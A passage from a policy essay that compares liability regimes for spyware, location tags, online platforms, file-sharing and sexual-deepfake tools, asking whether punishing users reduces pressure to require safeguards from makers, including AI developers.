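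The Polish inquiry produced some of the best evidence against NSO, which should have benefited if punishing users protects makers. Prosecutors had Poland's security agency examine the Pegasus system, and on October 12 they published the results in Prokuratura Krajowa's *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*. According to Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, the part of the server that infected phones had remained under NSO's exclusive control, and the Polish agency that ran Pegasus lacked passwords to many administrator accounts. Polish investigators could examine a customer's system because the customer was their own state, whereas WhatsApp's lawyers had fought for years to get at Pegasus's code.

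Prime Minister Donald Tusk, himself a target, says NSO had "full access" to the data. Prosecutors say only that NSO had the technical means, and that they can't tell whether it looked at material from any particular case. NSO's control of the infection server also doesn't mean it chose whom to infect. Still, a company that runs the server has a chance to notice and stop misuse, and it can't easily describe itself as the seller of a tool it no longer controls. Most AI developers that offer a model over the internet are in that position.

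### Location tags

Bluetooth location tags are small, cheap trackers that people attach to keys or luggage. Nearby phones pick up a tag's signal, and the owner sees its location on a map. Someone who slips a tag into a woman's handbag can follow her in the same way. Unlike stalkerware, the tags have an obvious innocent use and are not primarily useful for spying.

Using a tag to stalk someone was already a crime when Apple began selling the AirTag in April 2021. Every state had a stalking offence, and California had banned tracking people with electronic devices in 1998. Florida outlawed secret tracking devices in 2015 and made the offence a felony in 2024, after Apple had added most of its safeguards.

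| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | AirTag goes on sale. iPhones warn of an unknown tag moving with them, and a tag separated from its owner beeps after three days |
| June 2021 | Apple shortens the wait before the beep to between 8 and 24 hours |
| December 2021 | Apple releases an Android app that looks for nearby tags when the user asks it to |
| February 2022 | Apple announces a set-up warning that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places |
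| December 2022 | Two women sue Apple in California |
| May 2023 | Apple and Google propose a common standard for alerts |
| July 2023 | Google starts adding automatic AirTag alerts to Android phones |
| March 2024 | A judge lets part of the suit against Apple proceed |
| May 2024 | iPhones and Android phones both begin to warn of compatible tags from any maker |

The plaintiffs in *Hughes v. Apple* said Apple had released a dangerous product without adequate protection. They sued after Apple had made its early changes, so the suit didn't cause those. It may have helped bring about the common standard, which followed five months later, though Apple and Google had other reasons to want one. More than three dozen people eventually joined the suit, and Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of their claims. He let three plaintiffs pursue negligence and product defect claims under California law,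 but said Apple might still be right that the law required nothing more of it. A stalker's crime did not automatically end those claims, because Apple has no immunity like the gun makers' and could only argue that the stalker was a superseding cause.

Bad publicity is a better explanation for the early changes. Days after the launch, a Washington Post columnist had a colleague track him with a tag and found the protections weak. Apple shortened the delay a month later. The order in which people got protection also suggests a commercial motive. iPhone owners had automatic alerts from the first day, while Android owners waited 27 months and then got them from Google. The person a tag follows may be an Apple customer, so Apple had a commercial reason to protect her that Beretta never had for protecting Josh Adames. Apple had much less reason to protect people with another company's phone.

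The alerts and the stalking offences do seem to help each other. An alert makes the offence easier to enforce, because many victims would otherwise never know there was anything to report, and it is more useful when police can act on it. In 2022 the news site Motherboard described 150 reports mentioning AirTags, which it had requested from police departments. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because her phone had warned her about someone else's tag. Each tag has a serial number, which Apple can match to an account if police make a valid legal request. Apple said in February 2022 that its information had led police to offenders whom prosecutors then charged. However, 50 reports from a handful of departments don't show how many stalkers were convicted or deterred.

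The drawback of alerts is that they also warn a thief that a stolen bag contains a tracker. Tile, one of Apple's competitors, responded in February 2023 by letting customers hide their tags from its own scanning feature. These customers had to verify their identity, let Tile share their details with police, and accept a $1 million penalty if a court convicted them of stalking with a tag. Tile was offering to remove a safeguard for customers who accepted a greater threat of punishment.

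Having to give Tile identity documents may deter a few stalkers. But most people couldn't pay the $1 million penalty, so it is much smaller in practice than it sounds. It also applies only after a conviction, and a victim who scans for a hidden tag and finds nothing is less likely to go to the police. Of the products in this section, Tile's hidden mode comes closest to the moral hazard claim, though Tile removed the safeguard to help customers whose bags are stolen, and its decision didn't depend on prosecutors punishing anyone.

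## Online platforms: users liable, companies immune

Victims could sue Apple over its location tags because no statute protected the company. When a stalker uses a dating app or a message board, Section 230, a 1996 law, usually protects the company that runs it, but the stalker is still liable for what he posts.

### What Section 230 covers

The law bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Judges break this into three conditions for immunity, as the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) did in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must be based on information from someone else, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher of that information. Nearly every website and app meets the first condition, so the parties mostly argue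 over the other two.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a ruling that had punished a company for its safeguards. Prodigy, an early online service, screened its message boards for offensive posts. In 1995 a New York judge held that this made Prodigy a publisher, and therefore liable for a libel it had missed. A few years earlier, another judge had found that CompuServe, which didn't screen posts, wasn't liable. Section 230 removed the reason these rulings gave companies to stop screening in order to avoid lawsuits.

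Section 230 protects companies much more than the superseding-cause defense does. That defense is weaker for a company that had warning of the crime, but under Section 230 the warning usually makes no difference. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received abusive calls and complained to the company, but more advertisements appeared and the calls continued. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that America Online was immune even after his complaints. The judges feared that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone objected to, and would discourage them from investigating, since whatever they found would count as notice.

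Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act adds a removal duty for intimate images. Otherwise the immunity depends on who wrote the content, not on whether writing it was a crime or whether anyone went to prison. A new offence for users therefore can't widen Section 230 immunity as it can widen the gun makers' immunity. Section 230 cases are good evidence of what companies do when they are immune, but they do little to show that punishing users makes companies immune.

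### The men at Matthew Herrick's door

Matthew Herrick closed his account on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, in November 2015, when he and his boyfriend became exclusive. After they separated, the boyfriend began creating Grindr profiles in Herrick's name. The profiles invited men to Herrick's home and workplace for sex, and messages told some of them to expect him to resist as part of a rape fantasy. Herrick alleged that about 1,100 men responded between October 2016 and March 2017, according to the trial judge's opinion in *Herrick v. Grindr* (Caproni, 2018). He and others reported the profiles about 100 times and got only automated replies.

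Herrick's complaint listed safeguards that Grindr lacked. Software could have found other profiles that used his photographs, and keyword searches could have picked out the messages. Checks on internet addresses and device numbers might have stopped the same man from opening new accounts. Grindr could also have flagged impersonating accounts tied to Herrick's address or his former boyfriend's. Herrick said similar apps could remove offensive content within 24 hours, while Grindr told him it could act only on profiles he reported one at a time.

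On the day Herrick sued, a state judge ordered Grindr to disable the fake profiles. Grindr moved the case to federal court, where Judge Valerie Caproni declined to extend the order and later dismissed the case. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2019. It reasoned that the missing features mattered to Herrick only because they would have made it harder to post the profiles or easier to take them down, and that deciding what to post and take down is a publisher's role. Grindr's matching and location features didn't make it liable either, because they were "neutral assistance" offered to honest and dishonest users alike.

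Herrick's case had other problems besides Section 230. The judges rejected his argument that Grindr should have warned him, since he had closed his account almost a year before the harassment began. His claim that Grindr had deceived him failed partly because its terms of service disclaimed any duty to monitor users. But because of Section 230, no court considered whether the lack of photo-matching made the app defective.

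Criminal law did reach the former boyfriend, Oscar Juan Carlos Gutierrez, but slowly. The men kept coming after Herrick obtained an order of protection. Police took almost a year to arrest Gutierrez, who went to prison in November 2019 for criminal contempt, identity theft and stalking, according to Magzter's *To Match a Predator*. Grindr had already won its appeal by then, so his punishment can't have caused its immunity. Herrick knew from the start who was responsible, so catching Gutierrez was not the main difficulty. Herrick needed someone to stop the profiles that week, and Grindr was much better placed to do that than the police.

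Two advocacy groups filed briefs on opposite sides. EPIC (2018), a privacy organisation, told the appeals court that Congress wanted companies to police their services and had not given them "carte blanche to ignore harassment and abuse". EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the dismissal as a victory for free expression online. EFF's worry has some force even in this case. Herrick also wanted Grindr to block software that hides a user's location, and blocking it could endanger users in countries that punish gay sex. Matching photographs carries much less risk for honest users, and neither group's argument justifies ignoring 100 complaints about one man.

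The same thing happened in a case where the state had already punished most of the offenders. A 15-year-old boy told Grindr he was 18, matched with four men and was raped by each of them. Three are in jail and the fourth is at large. The boy's suit over the app's design failed in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, comments in *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims* that "even though the legal system punished the wrongdoers, the lawsuits continue". He seems to regard the prison sentences as a reason for the matter to end there. The political channel depends on this attitude, but the court didn't rely on it and would have rejected the suit even if all four men had escaped.

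### Snapchat's speed filter

The Ninth Circuit had earlier let a design claim against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, go ahead. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles an hour, ran off the road and died. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used a Snapchat filter that printed his speed on a picture. Their parents said many users believed Snapchat, which hands out trophies without explaining how to earn them, would reward a picture taken at 100 miles an hour. They also said Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three other accidents.

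In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Wardlaw (2021) held for the court that Section 230 didn't apply. The parents objected to the filter and the rewards, which Snap had made itself. Snap could have reduced the danger of speeding without changing anything its users posted. But Wardlaw added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other people's speeding pictures.

Grindr's missing safeguards fall on the other side of that line, because they would have worked by blocking or removing what another user wrote. Most safeguards against people who use an app to threaten, trick or find their victims would work the same way. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, thought the most likely reading was that Section 230 still covers designs that lead to harmful content from users, which would include most lawsuits. The later Grindr ruling supports his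 reading. An AI developer's position is different because its own model writes the words or draws the picture, and the *Lemmon* opinion repeats the older rule that companies can be liable for content they help create.

Snap removed the speed filter in June 2021, about six weeks after the ruling, and said few people used it. The company had kept the filter through years of accidents and complaints, so the prospect of a trial probably influenced the decision, though bad publicity had been building too. The drivers' own offences did not end the claims against Snap. In 2022, Georgia's supreme court ruled in a case about a driver who hit another car while allegedly using the filter. It held that a maker's duty to design a product with care can extend to someone else's deliberate misuse.

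### The social media trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have since sued social media companies over the design of their platforms, mostly arguing that features such as endless scrolling addict children and damage their mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley, won $6 million, and Meta owes 70% of it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

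Meta argued that Section 230 should have defeated the claim because other people's content had addicted the plaintiff, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. In July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta had appealed. The appeal matters more than the $6 million verdict because many other cases rest on the same legal theory.

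| When in 2026 | Case | Main claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta, jury | Unfair and deceptive practices | $375 million penalty |
| March | Kaley against Meta and YouTube | Negligent design or operation | $6 million, Meta appealed |
| May | Kentucky school district against Meta and others | Cost of harm to pupils' mental health | Settled before trial |
| August | New Mexico against Meta, judge | Public nuisance | $567 million and new safeguards, Meta says it will appeal |
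| August | States against Meta | Hiding or playing down harm to minors | Settled for up to $17.1 billion and design changes |
| October | New Mexico against Meta | Deceiving users about privacy and moderation | $25 billion |
| Autumn | Second Los Angeles trial, Meta and Snap | Harm to children's mental health | Both settled during jury selection |

The Kentucky district's suit was a test case for about 1,200 others, according to Fortune (2026). The states' settlement resolved claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* says the federal judge approved a deal with 29 states, presumably because others had sued elsewhere. The $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

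Much of this money has little to do with stopping criminals. The states' trial concerned whether Meta had concealed harm to children (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*), and the $25 billion order punished Meta for misleading its users (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Claims like these fall outside Section 230 because they concern what the company itself said. They give a company a reason to be honest about its safeguards, but it could also protect itself by promising less, as Grindr did in its terms of service.

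New Mexico's nuisance case against Meta most closely resembles a case about misuse by other people. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta's platforms helped adults to exploit children sexually. In May 2024 it also announced charges against three men who had allegedly used Meta's apps to approach people they believed were children, and it used the arrests to criticise the company. The jury later found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, each carrying the maximum penalty of $5,000, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

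In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered changes for children in New Mexico. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta must not recommend children's accounts to adults or let adults message children they aren't connected to. The judge thought that recommended connections between adults and teenagers did the most harm in cases of grooming and sexual extortion, according to Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*. He treated recommending connections as something a company can do carelessly, whereas the judges in Herrick's case had called Grindr's similar matching feature neutral assistance. Appeals courts will have to decide how far his reasoning extends.

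*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge left autoplay and endless scrolling alone, partly because ordering changes to them might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also set no deadline for the changes he did order. So by late 2026, lawsuits over platform design had produced large payments and some promised or ordered safeguards, but Section 230 still affected which safeguards a judge would order.

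### Germany's NetzDG

Germany offers the closest thing to an experiment because it changed platforms' duties but left users' offences as they were. Inciting hatred, making threats and displaying Nazi symbols were already crimes, both online and offline. Platforms in Germany also lacked the immunity of Section 230, since under European rules a host could lose its protection if it knew of an illegal post and left it up. When government testers reported criminal posts as ordinary users in early 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

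The Bundestag passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in June 2017, and it applied fully from January 2018. The law covered social networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany and listed about 20 existing offences. Companies had to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Large ones also had to publish reports on how they handled complaints. Companies risked fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision.

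Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared tweets by followers of Germany's far-right AfD party with tweets by followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ. Both groups write in German, but Austria had no law like NetzDG at the time. After NetzDG, hateful language in the Germans' tweets about migration and similar subjects fell in both intensity and volume relative to the Austrians'. The Germans' tweets on other subjects didn't change, which makes it less likely that the far right had become more civil in general.

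Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, also studied physical attacks. Attacks on refugees were already falling, from more than 3,500 in 2016 to about 2,200 in 2017, so simply comparing years would overstate NetzDG's effect. The study instead compared towns with many and few far-right Facebook users. After the law, attacks fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of how much towns typically differ) of extra far-right use. This effect is small, and the estimate assumes that both kinds of town would otherwise have followed the same trend. Violence might have fallen most in the towns where it had risen most during the refugee crisis, even without the law.

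These studies suggest that platform duties achieved something that punishing users had not. They can't show whether punishing users had made the platforms careless, because Germany didn't vary the punishment of users. The large difference between YouTube and Twitter in 2017 counts against that idea, because their users faced the same criminal law.

Critics of NetzDG worried more about lawful speech, because a platform risked a fine for leaving an illegal post up but none for deleting a legal one, and it had to decide quickly without a judge. In the law's first days, Twitter suspended the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* over a parody of an AfD politician. But platforms left up most of the posts reported under the law. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of them, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. Facebook counted only 1,704 such posts because it kept the NetzDG form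 separate from its usual reporting button, and in 2019 the authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting.

Later figures look worse for the platforms. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined comments that had disappeared from German pages in 2023 and judged that 99.7% of those on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. These figures don't isolate the effect of NetzDG, because platforms delete far more under their own rules than under German law, and page owners and commenters can delete comments too. The fear of over-removal is reasonable, but no study has measured how much over-removal the law caused.

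Germany later tried to make platforms help with prosecutions. From February 2022 they had to send some illegal posts and their authors' details to the federal police, but Google and Meta challenged the duty, and a court in Cologne ruled that it violated European law. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024. Britain set its own platform duties in the Online Safety Act, and its regulator investigated X under that law in 2026 over the chatbot Grok.

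### Suing file-sharers and suing the software makers

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, so the music industry could sue both users and companies, and it started with the companies. Napster, the first popular service for swapping songs, shut down in 2001 after losing in court. Record and film companies then sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software, but a trial judge ruled for the software companies in April 2003. Two months later the record industry announced that it would sue individual file-sharers. It filed the first 261 cases that September and had sued or threatened about 35,000 people by the time it stopped in 2008. Most paid a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who fought her case, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

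In this example, the difficulty of holding makers liable came first and helped prompt the campaign against users. The industry kept pursuing makers during that campaign, and in 2005 it won the Grokster case at the US Supreme Court. The justices held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. The evidence of that aim included advertising aimed at former Napster users and the companies' failure to develop any filter. But the court added that the lack of a filter would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. Grokster closed in November 2005, and in 2010 a judgment shut down the main functions of LimeWire, another popular program.

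Suing users had some effect. The share of American internet users who told the Pew Internet Project that they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may only have stopped admitting it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers and found that the heaviest sharers cut back most, but that plenty of music remained available. Neither kind of lawsuit ended file-sharing. Cheap legal downloads and then streaming probably did more to reduce it, by giving people less reason to infringe.

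Cox v. Sony concerned whether a company is liable for infringement by its users that it knows about but hasn't encouraged. Over two years, Cox, an internet provider, received about 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers. It disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the damages, and in March 2026 the US Supreme Court rejected the remaining liability. It held that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Continuing to supply the service while knowing about infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the rule removes providers' incentive to act against infringers.

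So a company can have almost no duty to stop its users even without statutory immunity. The ruling concerns copyright, but its reasoning resembles the court's reasoning about gun makers and dealers the previous June. Record companies that can't recover damages from providers now have more reason to sue subscribers again, as they did in 2003.

### Why immune companies moderate anyway

American platforms employ thousands of moderators even though they are largely immune from liability for what users post, and much of what they delete is legal. They therefore have other reasons to build safeguards, and pressure from advertisers is one. In 2017 AT&T, Verizon and other large companies pulled advertisements from YouTube after learning that some had run beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. But advertisers' influence has limits. More than 1,000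 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but Facebook had millions of advertisers and its revenue kept growing.

App stores can apply more pressure, because a phone app that Apple and Google refuse to carry loses most of its new users. Apple removed Tumblr in November 2018 after child abuse images got past the site's filters, and Tumblr banned all adult content the next month. Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Apple let Parler back that spring after it agreed to moderate more. Parler then hid some posts on iPhones but left them visible on its website, where Apple had no power to demand safeguards.

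Users also put pressure on platforms to moderate, since many leave a site full of abuse or spam. But some users want less moderation, and owners have their own views. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company cut its moderation staff and restored many banned accounts. Musk said the following July that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Section 230 and the penalties for users who broke the law stayed the same after the sale, so they can't explain the change in moderation.

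Comparing an immune company with a liable one therefore doesn't fully measure the effect of immunity. Commercial pressure also protects some people much better than others. A company notices hateful posts beside an advertisement because the advertiser complains. Gutierrez's messages to strangers were private, no advertiser's name appeared beside them, and the man they harmed had closed his account a year earlier.

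## Sexual deepfakes: laws on users first, then on tools

Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, include websites, phone apps and features of general image models. Advertisers have little influence over the websites, and the websites' customers don't want a filter, so safeguards on these tools will mostly have to come from the law.

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of whether punishing users weakens political pressure to regulate developers. Lawmakers in most places started with the people who make or share the pictures. If that had satisfied them, we would expect them to have been slow to put duties on platforms and tools.

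| Place | Offences for users | Duties on platforms | Action on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State laws from 2019, federal publishing offence from May 2025 | 48-hour removal from May 2026 | San Francisco sued websites in August 2024, no federal ban |
| England and Wales | Sharing from January 2024, creating or requesting from February 2026 | Online Safety Act duties from March 2025 | Ban from June 2026 |
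| South Korea | Making for distribution from June 2020, possessing or viewing from October 2024 | Removal duties from December 2020 | No ban apparent |
| European Union | Left to member states, common minimum due by June 2027 | Digital Services Act | Ban agreed in May 2026, due to apply from December |

### The United States

Virginia extended its revenge pornography offence to faked images in July 2019, and most states had some law on sexual deepfakes by the time President Trump signed the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The Act criminalizes "knowingly publishing" an intimate image without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. Making a fake nude and keeping it private doesn't break this law.

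The same act put a duty on platforms, so Congress evidently did not think punishing users was enough. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to give people a way to report such images. They must remove an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation for platforms that fail to comply. The FTC wrote to major platforms the week before the deadline to remind them. It has also advised companies to use hashing, a kind of digital fingerprint, to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review (2026).

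The removal duty applies to services that host what users post. It probably doesn't cover a site that sends a fake nude only to the person who ordered it, and Congress put no duty on the companies that make the tools.

San Francisco's city attorney had already sued some of those companies in August 2024, when he filed a case against the operators of 16 nudification websites that had received about 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city relied on a California law that lets officials sue a business for breaking other laws, including the ones against deepfake pornography and child abuse images. Laws written with users in mind therefore gave the city grounds to sue the makers. Several of the sites closed or blocked Californians, and one operator settled for $100,000. In October 2025 California also let victims sue companies that knowingly keep providing services to deepfake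 pornography sites.

### England and Wales

British law on this subject changed faster, and its text shows more about how the two kinds of law are connected. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became a specific offence in January 2024. In June 2025, Parliament passed an offence of creating one or asking someone else to create one, but ministers didn't bring it into force until February 6, 2026. Critics accused the government of delaying, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the scandal over X's chatbot Grok that January with prompting it to act.

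Three days earlier the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), had described a gap in its powers. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. If a standalone chatbot neither searches the web nor lets users see each other's results, the pictures it makes generally fall outside the act. So from February 6 a man who requested a fake nude of a colleague from such a chatbot was committing a crime, but Ofcom couldn't investigate the company for producing it.

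Lawyers used the new offence to argue for going further. James Clark of the law firm Spencer West said the existing law "criminalizes the individual creator" but that there was a growing consensus that it should target the source (Hodge (2026), in *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*). The government had promised a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, before the Grok scandal. When ministers proposed the text of the ban in February, they wrote that it would target the people who design, supply and profit from the tools, rather than individual users (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

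The ban is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and took effect on June 29, less than five months after the offence of creating the images did. It is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was meant for that use, so the maker's claims about it don't settle the matter. Directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are guilty too.

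Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool from making such pictures without the subject's consent. This rewards safeguards much more directly than negligence law does, because the maker has to prove that it was careful. A company could present its filters, consent checks and records of both to a jury, while a site that advertises undressing classmates would have no such evidence. It is less clear whether the offence covers a general image model with a weak filter, because a reasonable person might well conclude that its developer supplied it for making pictures of all kinds.

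The tool ban also relies on the user offence. Section 99 defines an intimate image by reference to the offence of creating one, so Parliament didn't have to debate the definition again. Platform duties also build on user offences. The Online Safety Act lists "priority" offences, and platforms must take active measures to keep content that amounts to one of them away from users. Hanson and Levitt proposed adding the offences of creating and requesting such images to that list, which they couldn't have done if neither had been a crime. Both examples fit the complement claim better than the moral hazard claim.

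The 2026 act also requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading them again, and AI chatbots are due to come under the rules on illegal content (MLex, 2026, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*). Ofcom has separately finalised rules that would make large platforms detect previously uncatalogued child abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. Those rules start in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

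One section of the act does put the blame on users and spare developers. It creates an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, of making, possessing or supplying an AI model built or adapted to produce child abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says this "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets offenders who train ordinary models further on abuse images and sell the result. The offence would therefore not apply to someone who publishes a general model that others easily adapt for abuse, even if the publisher could have made the adaptation harder. The official text of the act still marks the section as not in force.

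It is too early to tell what effect the tool ban has had. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only in October. Many of the makers are abroad. The ban covers British people and companies acting overseas, but it gives prosecutors much less power over foreign ones.

### South Korea

South Korea has punished users for longer and on a larger scale. A law that took effect in June 2020 made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake in order to distribute it. That year, after a scandal over sexual blackmail on Telegram, the National Assembly also required large online services to remove sexual images that people had filmed or faked without consent. The removal rules had little effect on private chats on foreign apps.

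By 2024 the offence wasn't containing the problem. Police recorded 297 deepfake cases in the first seven months of the year, compared with 180 in all of 2023, and 74% of the 178 suspects booked were aged 10 to 19 (OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024)). That August, Koreans learned that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing fake sexual images of people they knew, many of them schoolgirls. The National Assembly responded within weeks by making it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also made creating them a crime even if the maker didn't intend to distribute them.

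South Korean police caught 963 people for deepfake sex crimes between August 28, 2024, and March 31, 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. Of these, 669 were teenagers, including 72 who were too young to prosecute. Police held 59 of the suspects in custody. In the year to October 2025, police booked 3,557 people for online sex crimes of all kinds and detained 221 of them, The Korea Herald reported. Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases, and nearly 62% of the suspects in those cases were teenagers (The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025)).

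It is unclear whether this reduced the number of deepfakes. In October 2024, after reports had peaked at more than 17 a day, police said that arrests had slowed the trend (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*). But the peak came during a national scandal, when many victims must have reported old cases, so reports would have fallen afterwards anyway. The 1,553 cases in the following year average more than four a day, about three times the rate before the scandal, though some of that increase must come from the wider offence and from victims being more willing to report.

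More recent figures look better. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), which summarises a Korean newspaper report, gives 419 arrests for January to July 2026, less than half the number in the first seven months of the crackdown. Arrests can fall because fewer people offend, but also because police have moved on to other work or the remaining offenders are harder to trace. The official counts are also hard to reconcile. Yoon's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double* (2025) cites police data showing 318 suspects for the whole of 2024, although police had announced 506 arrests by the end of that October. None of these figures measures how many images people made.

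South Korean officials now acknowledge that punishment has limits. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told an Amnesty International forum in the city in August 2026 that many young suspects hadn't realised they were committing a serious offence. A penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. Police had sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms, which answered 58% of them, and a regulator told the same forum that overseas sites rarely comply with takedown requests (The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026)).

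Speakers at the forum proposed better education, police liaison offices in the countries where platforms are based, and joining an international treaty on cybercrime. The newspaper's account mentions no proposal to regulate the makers of the tools, even though Cho called the tools remarkably easy to use. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content, which doesn't stop anyone from making a fake nude. Of the four places in the table, South Korea fits the political channel best, because it punishes even viewers and appears to have no ban on the tools. A feeling that the problem was solved is not the obvious explanation, though, because the state had tried to regulate platforms in 2020, it has little power over tool makers abroad, and the forum wouldn't have met if people had felt that way.

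### The European Union

In the EU the order is almost reversed. According to Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, EU law generally made creating sexual material a crime only for child abuse images, while other intimate images became criminal when someone distributed them. Panattoni suggested that where no law banned a platform built to make fake nudes, prosecutors might still charge its provider as an accomplice of its users. A 2024 directive requires member states to punish people who make and publish sexual deepfakes, with a deadline of June 2027.

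In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on systems that produce child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until December 2 to comply. As agreed, the ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. A company that offers a general image model with a poor filter therefore faces a clearer legal risk in the EU than in Britain.

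The EU agreed to ban the tools without first having a common offence for users, though several member states already had offences of their own.

### Whether the user offences cost time

The sequence can also be read the other way. Virginia began punishing users in 2019, and seven years later Congress still hasn't put a duty on tool makers. Nudification meanwhile became a business with hundreds of millions of visits. On this reading, legislators took the easy course, because a law against boys who humiliate classmates faced no opposing lobby and let politicians tell voters they had acted.

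The British creation offence gives this reading some support. After Parliament passed it, ministers took more than seven months to bring it into force, as one would expect if lawmakers wanted the law mainly for show. But the delay did little to protect the tool makers, because critics kept complaining about it and the government promised the tool ban before the offence took effect.

The timing of the technology also explains part of the gap. In June 2019 the maker of DeepNude, the first well-known nudification app, withdrew it within days of the first press reports. Few people could easily make a convincing fake until good image models became free to download in 2022. Tools were therefore still a small problem for a legislature to ignore in 2019, and San Francisco sued about two years after the problem became large.

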